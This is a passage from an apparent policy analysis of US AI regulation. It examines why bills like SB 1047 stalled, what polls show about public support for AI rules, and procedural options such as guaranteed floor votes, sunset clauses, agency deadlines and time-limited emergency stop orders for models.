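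Leading the Future's money cannot explain some of the best-known blocks. The network launched in August 2025, two months after Cruz tried to stop states from regulating AI and almost a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Cruz, Newsom and Trump, who had the most power to block rules, also had less to fear from attack ads in 2026 than politicians up for election that year. Cruz won a six-year term in 2024, Newsom could not run for governor again, and Trump cannot run for another term.

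Direct lobbying is a more plausible influence on them, since it can reach officials who aren't facing an election. Companies lobbied hard over SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and all three were weakened or failed to become law. But lobbyists often target politicians who already agree with them, so even a close match between lobbying and outcomes would not prove that the lobbying caused the outcomes.

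### What the public wants

In 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Because the question states a drawback of each option, it is a better test than asking whether people want AI to be safe.

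Support for a particular bill depends much more on the wording of the poll question. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described SB 1047 to Californians as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. In its three polls in summer 2024, between 59% and 70% supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told people about a new state regulator, potentially billions of dollars in fines and companies leaving California. In its poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

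Both descriptions left out important facts, and few respondents would have known enough to correct them. These polls, which predate the 2026 break-ins, are good evidence that most people want some rules, but poor evidence of what they think about audits, thresholds or release bans.

According to Stan, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Chow attributed part of the result in key races to opposition to data centres in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). But a voter can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills and have no opinion on frontier safety, so a senator who blocks an audit requirement can reasonably doubt that this will change many votes.

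### Guaranteed votes

Congress could change its procedures so that blocking a bill becomes harder or a mistaken law does less damage. It could, for example, guarantee certain bills a vote. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 already does something similar for resolutions that cancel new agency rules. If a Senate committee doesn't act on one within 20 days, 30 senators can take it to the floor, where debate lasts at most ten hours and a simple majority decides.

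Congress could extend this to AI safety bills that have, say, 15 sponsors from each party. In the worked example, bypassing the chair would raise the limit from 3 to 5, and replacing the 60-vote threshold with a simple majority would raise it to 7. The Senate could adopt the first change without the second.

A guaranteed vote wouldn't stop a presidential veto. It would also cover bills that override state law, unless Congress excluded them. If members couldn't amend a bill on the floor, its sponsors would have more power over its content, which is a serious drawback when the text is technical and a company may have helped write it.

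### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits the harm a bad law can do, because the law ends unless Congress renews it. This partly addresses the worry about repeal and may persuade doubtful members to vote yes.

An expiry date also gives blockers a second chance. In the example, if a law at 4.9 expired, the status quo would return to 1, and every veto player would have to agree again to restore the law. The federal assault weapons ban ended this way in 2004, when Congress did not renew it after ten years. An AI law's renewal date could fall in the middle of a crisis or just after an election. A guaranteed vote on renewal would at least prevent a safety law from expiring because a leader never scheduled a vote.

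An expiry date does not ensure a careful review. Congress put time limits on 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

### Agencies that can update the rules

If Congress lets an agency set thresholds and testing standards, the agency can respond to some new dangers without a new statute. But this also lets an agency head who dislikes safety rules delay them.

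To discourage such delay, Congress set deadlines in 1984 for rules on hazardous waste. If the Environmental Protection Agency missed them, a ban on burying the untreated waste would take effect automatically, which gave industry a reason to want the rules on time. An AI law could similarly apply a strict default standard from a fixed date unless the responsible agency had issued a better one.

Congress would also have to say plainly which rules the agency may change and by how much, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

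### Emergency powers

An emergency power would let an official stop a model within hours, without the usual votes. It is the only one of these remedies fast enough for an incident already under way. But it would also give one person great power over a company, and that person could misuse it or fail to use it.

The rules for ending an emergency matter as much as the rules for declaring one. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end a presidential emergency by its own vote, but a Supreme Court decision in 1983 made such votes subject to the president's veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him.

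An AI law could avoid that problem by making each stop order lapse after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it. The official would have to show evidence early, and the company would not need a vote in Congress to lift the order.
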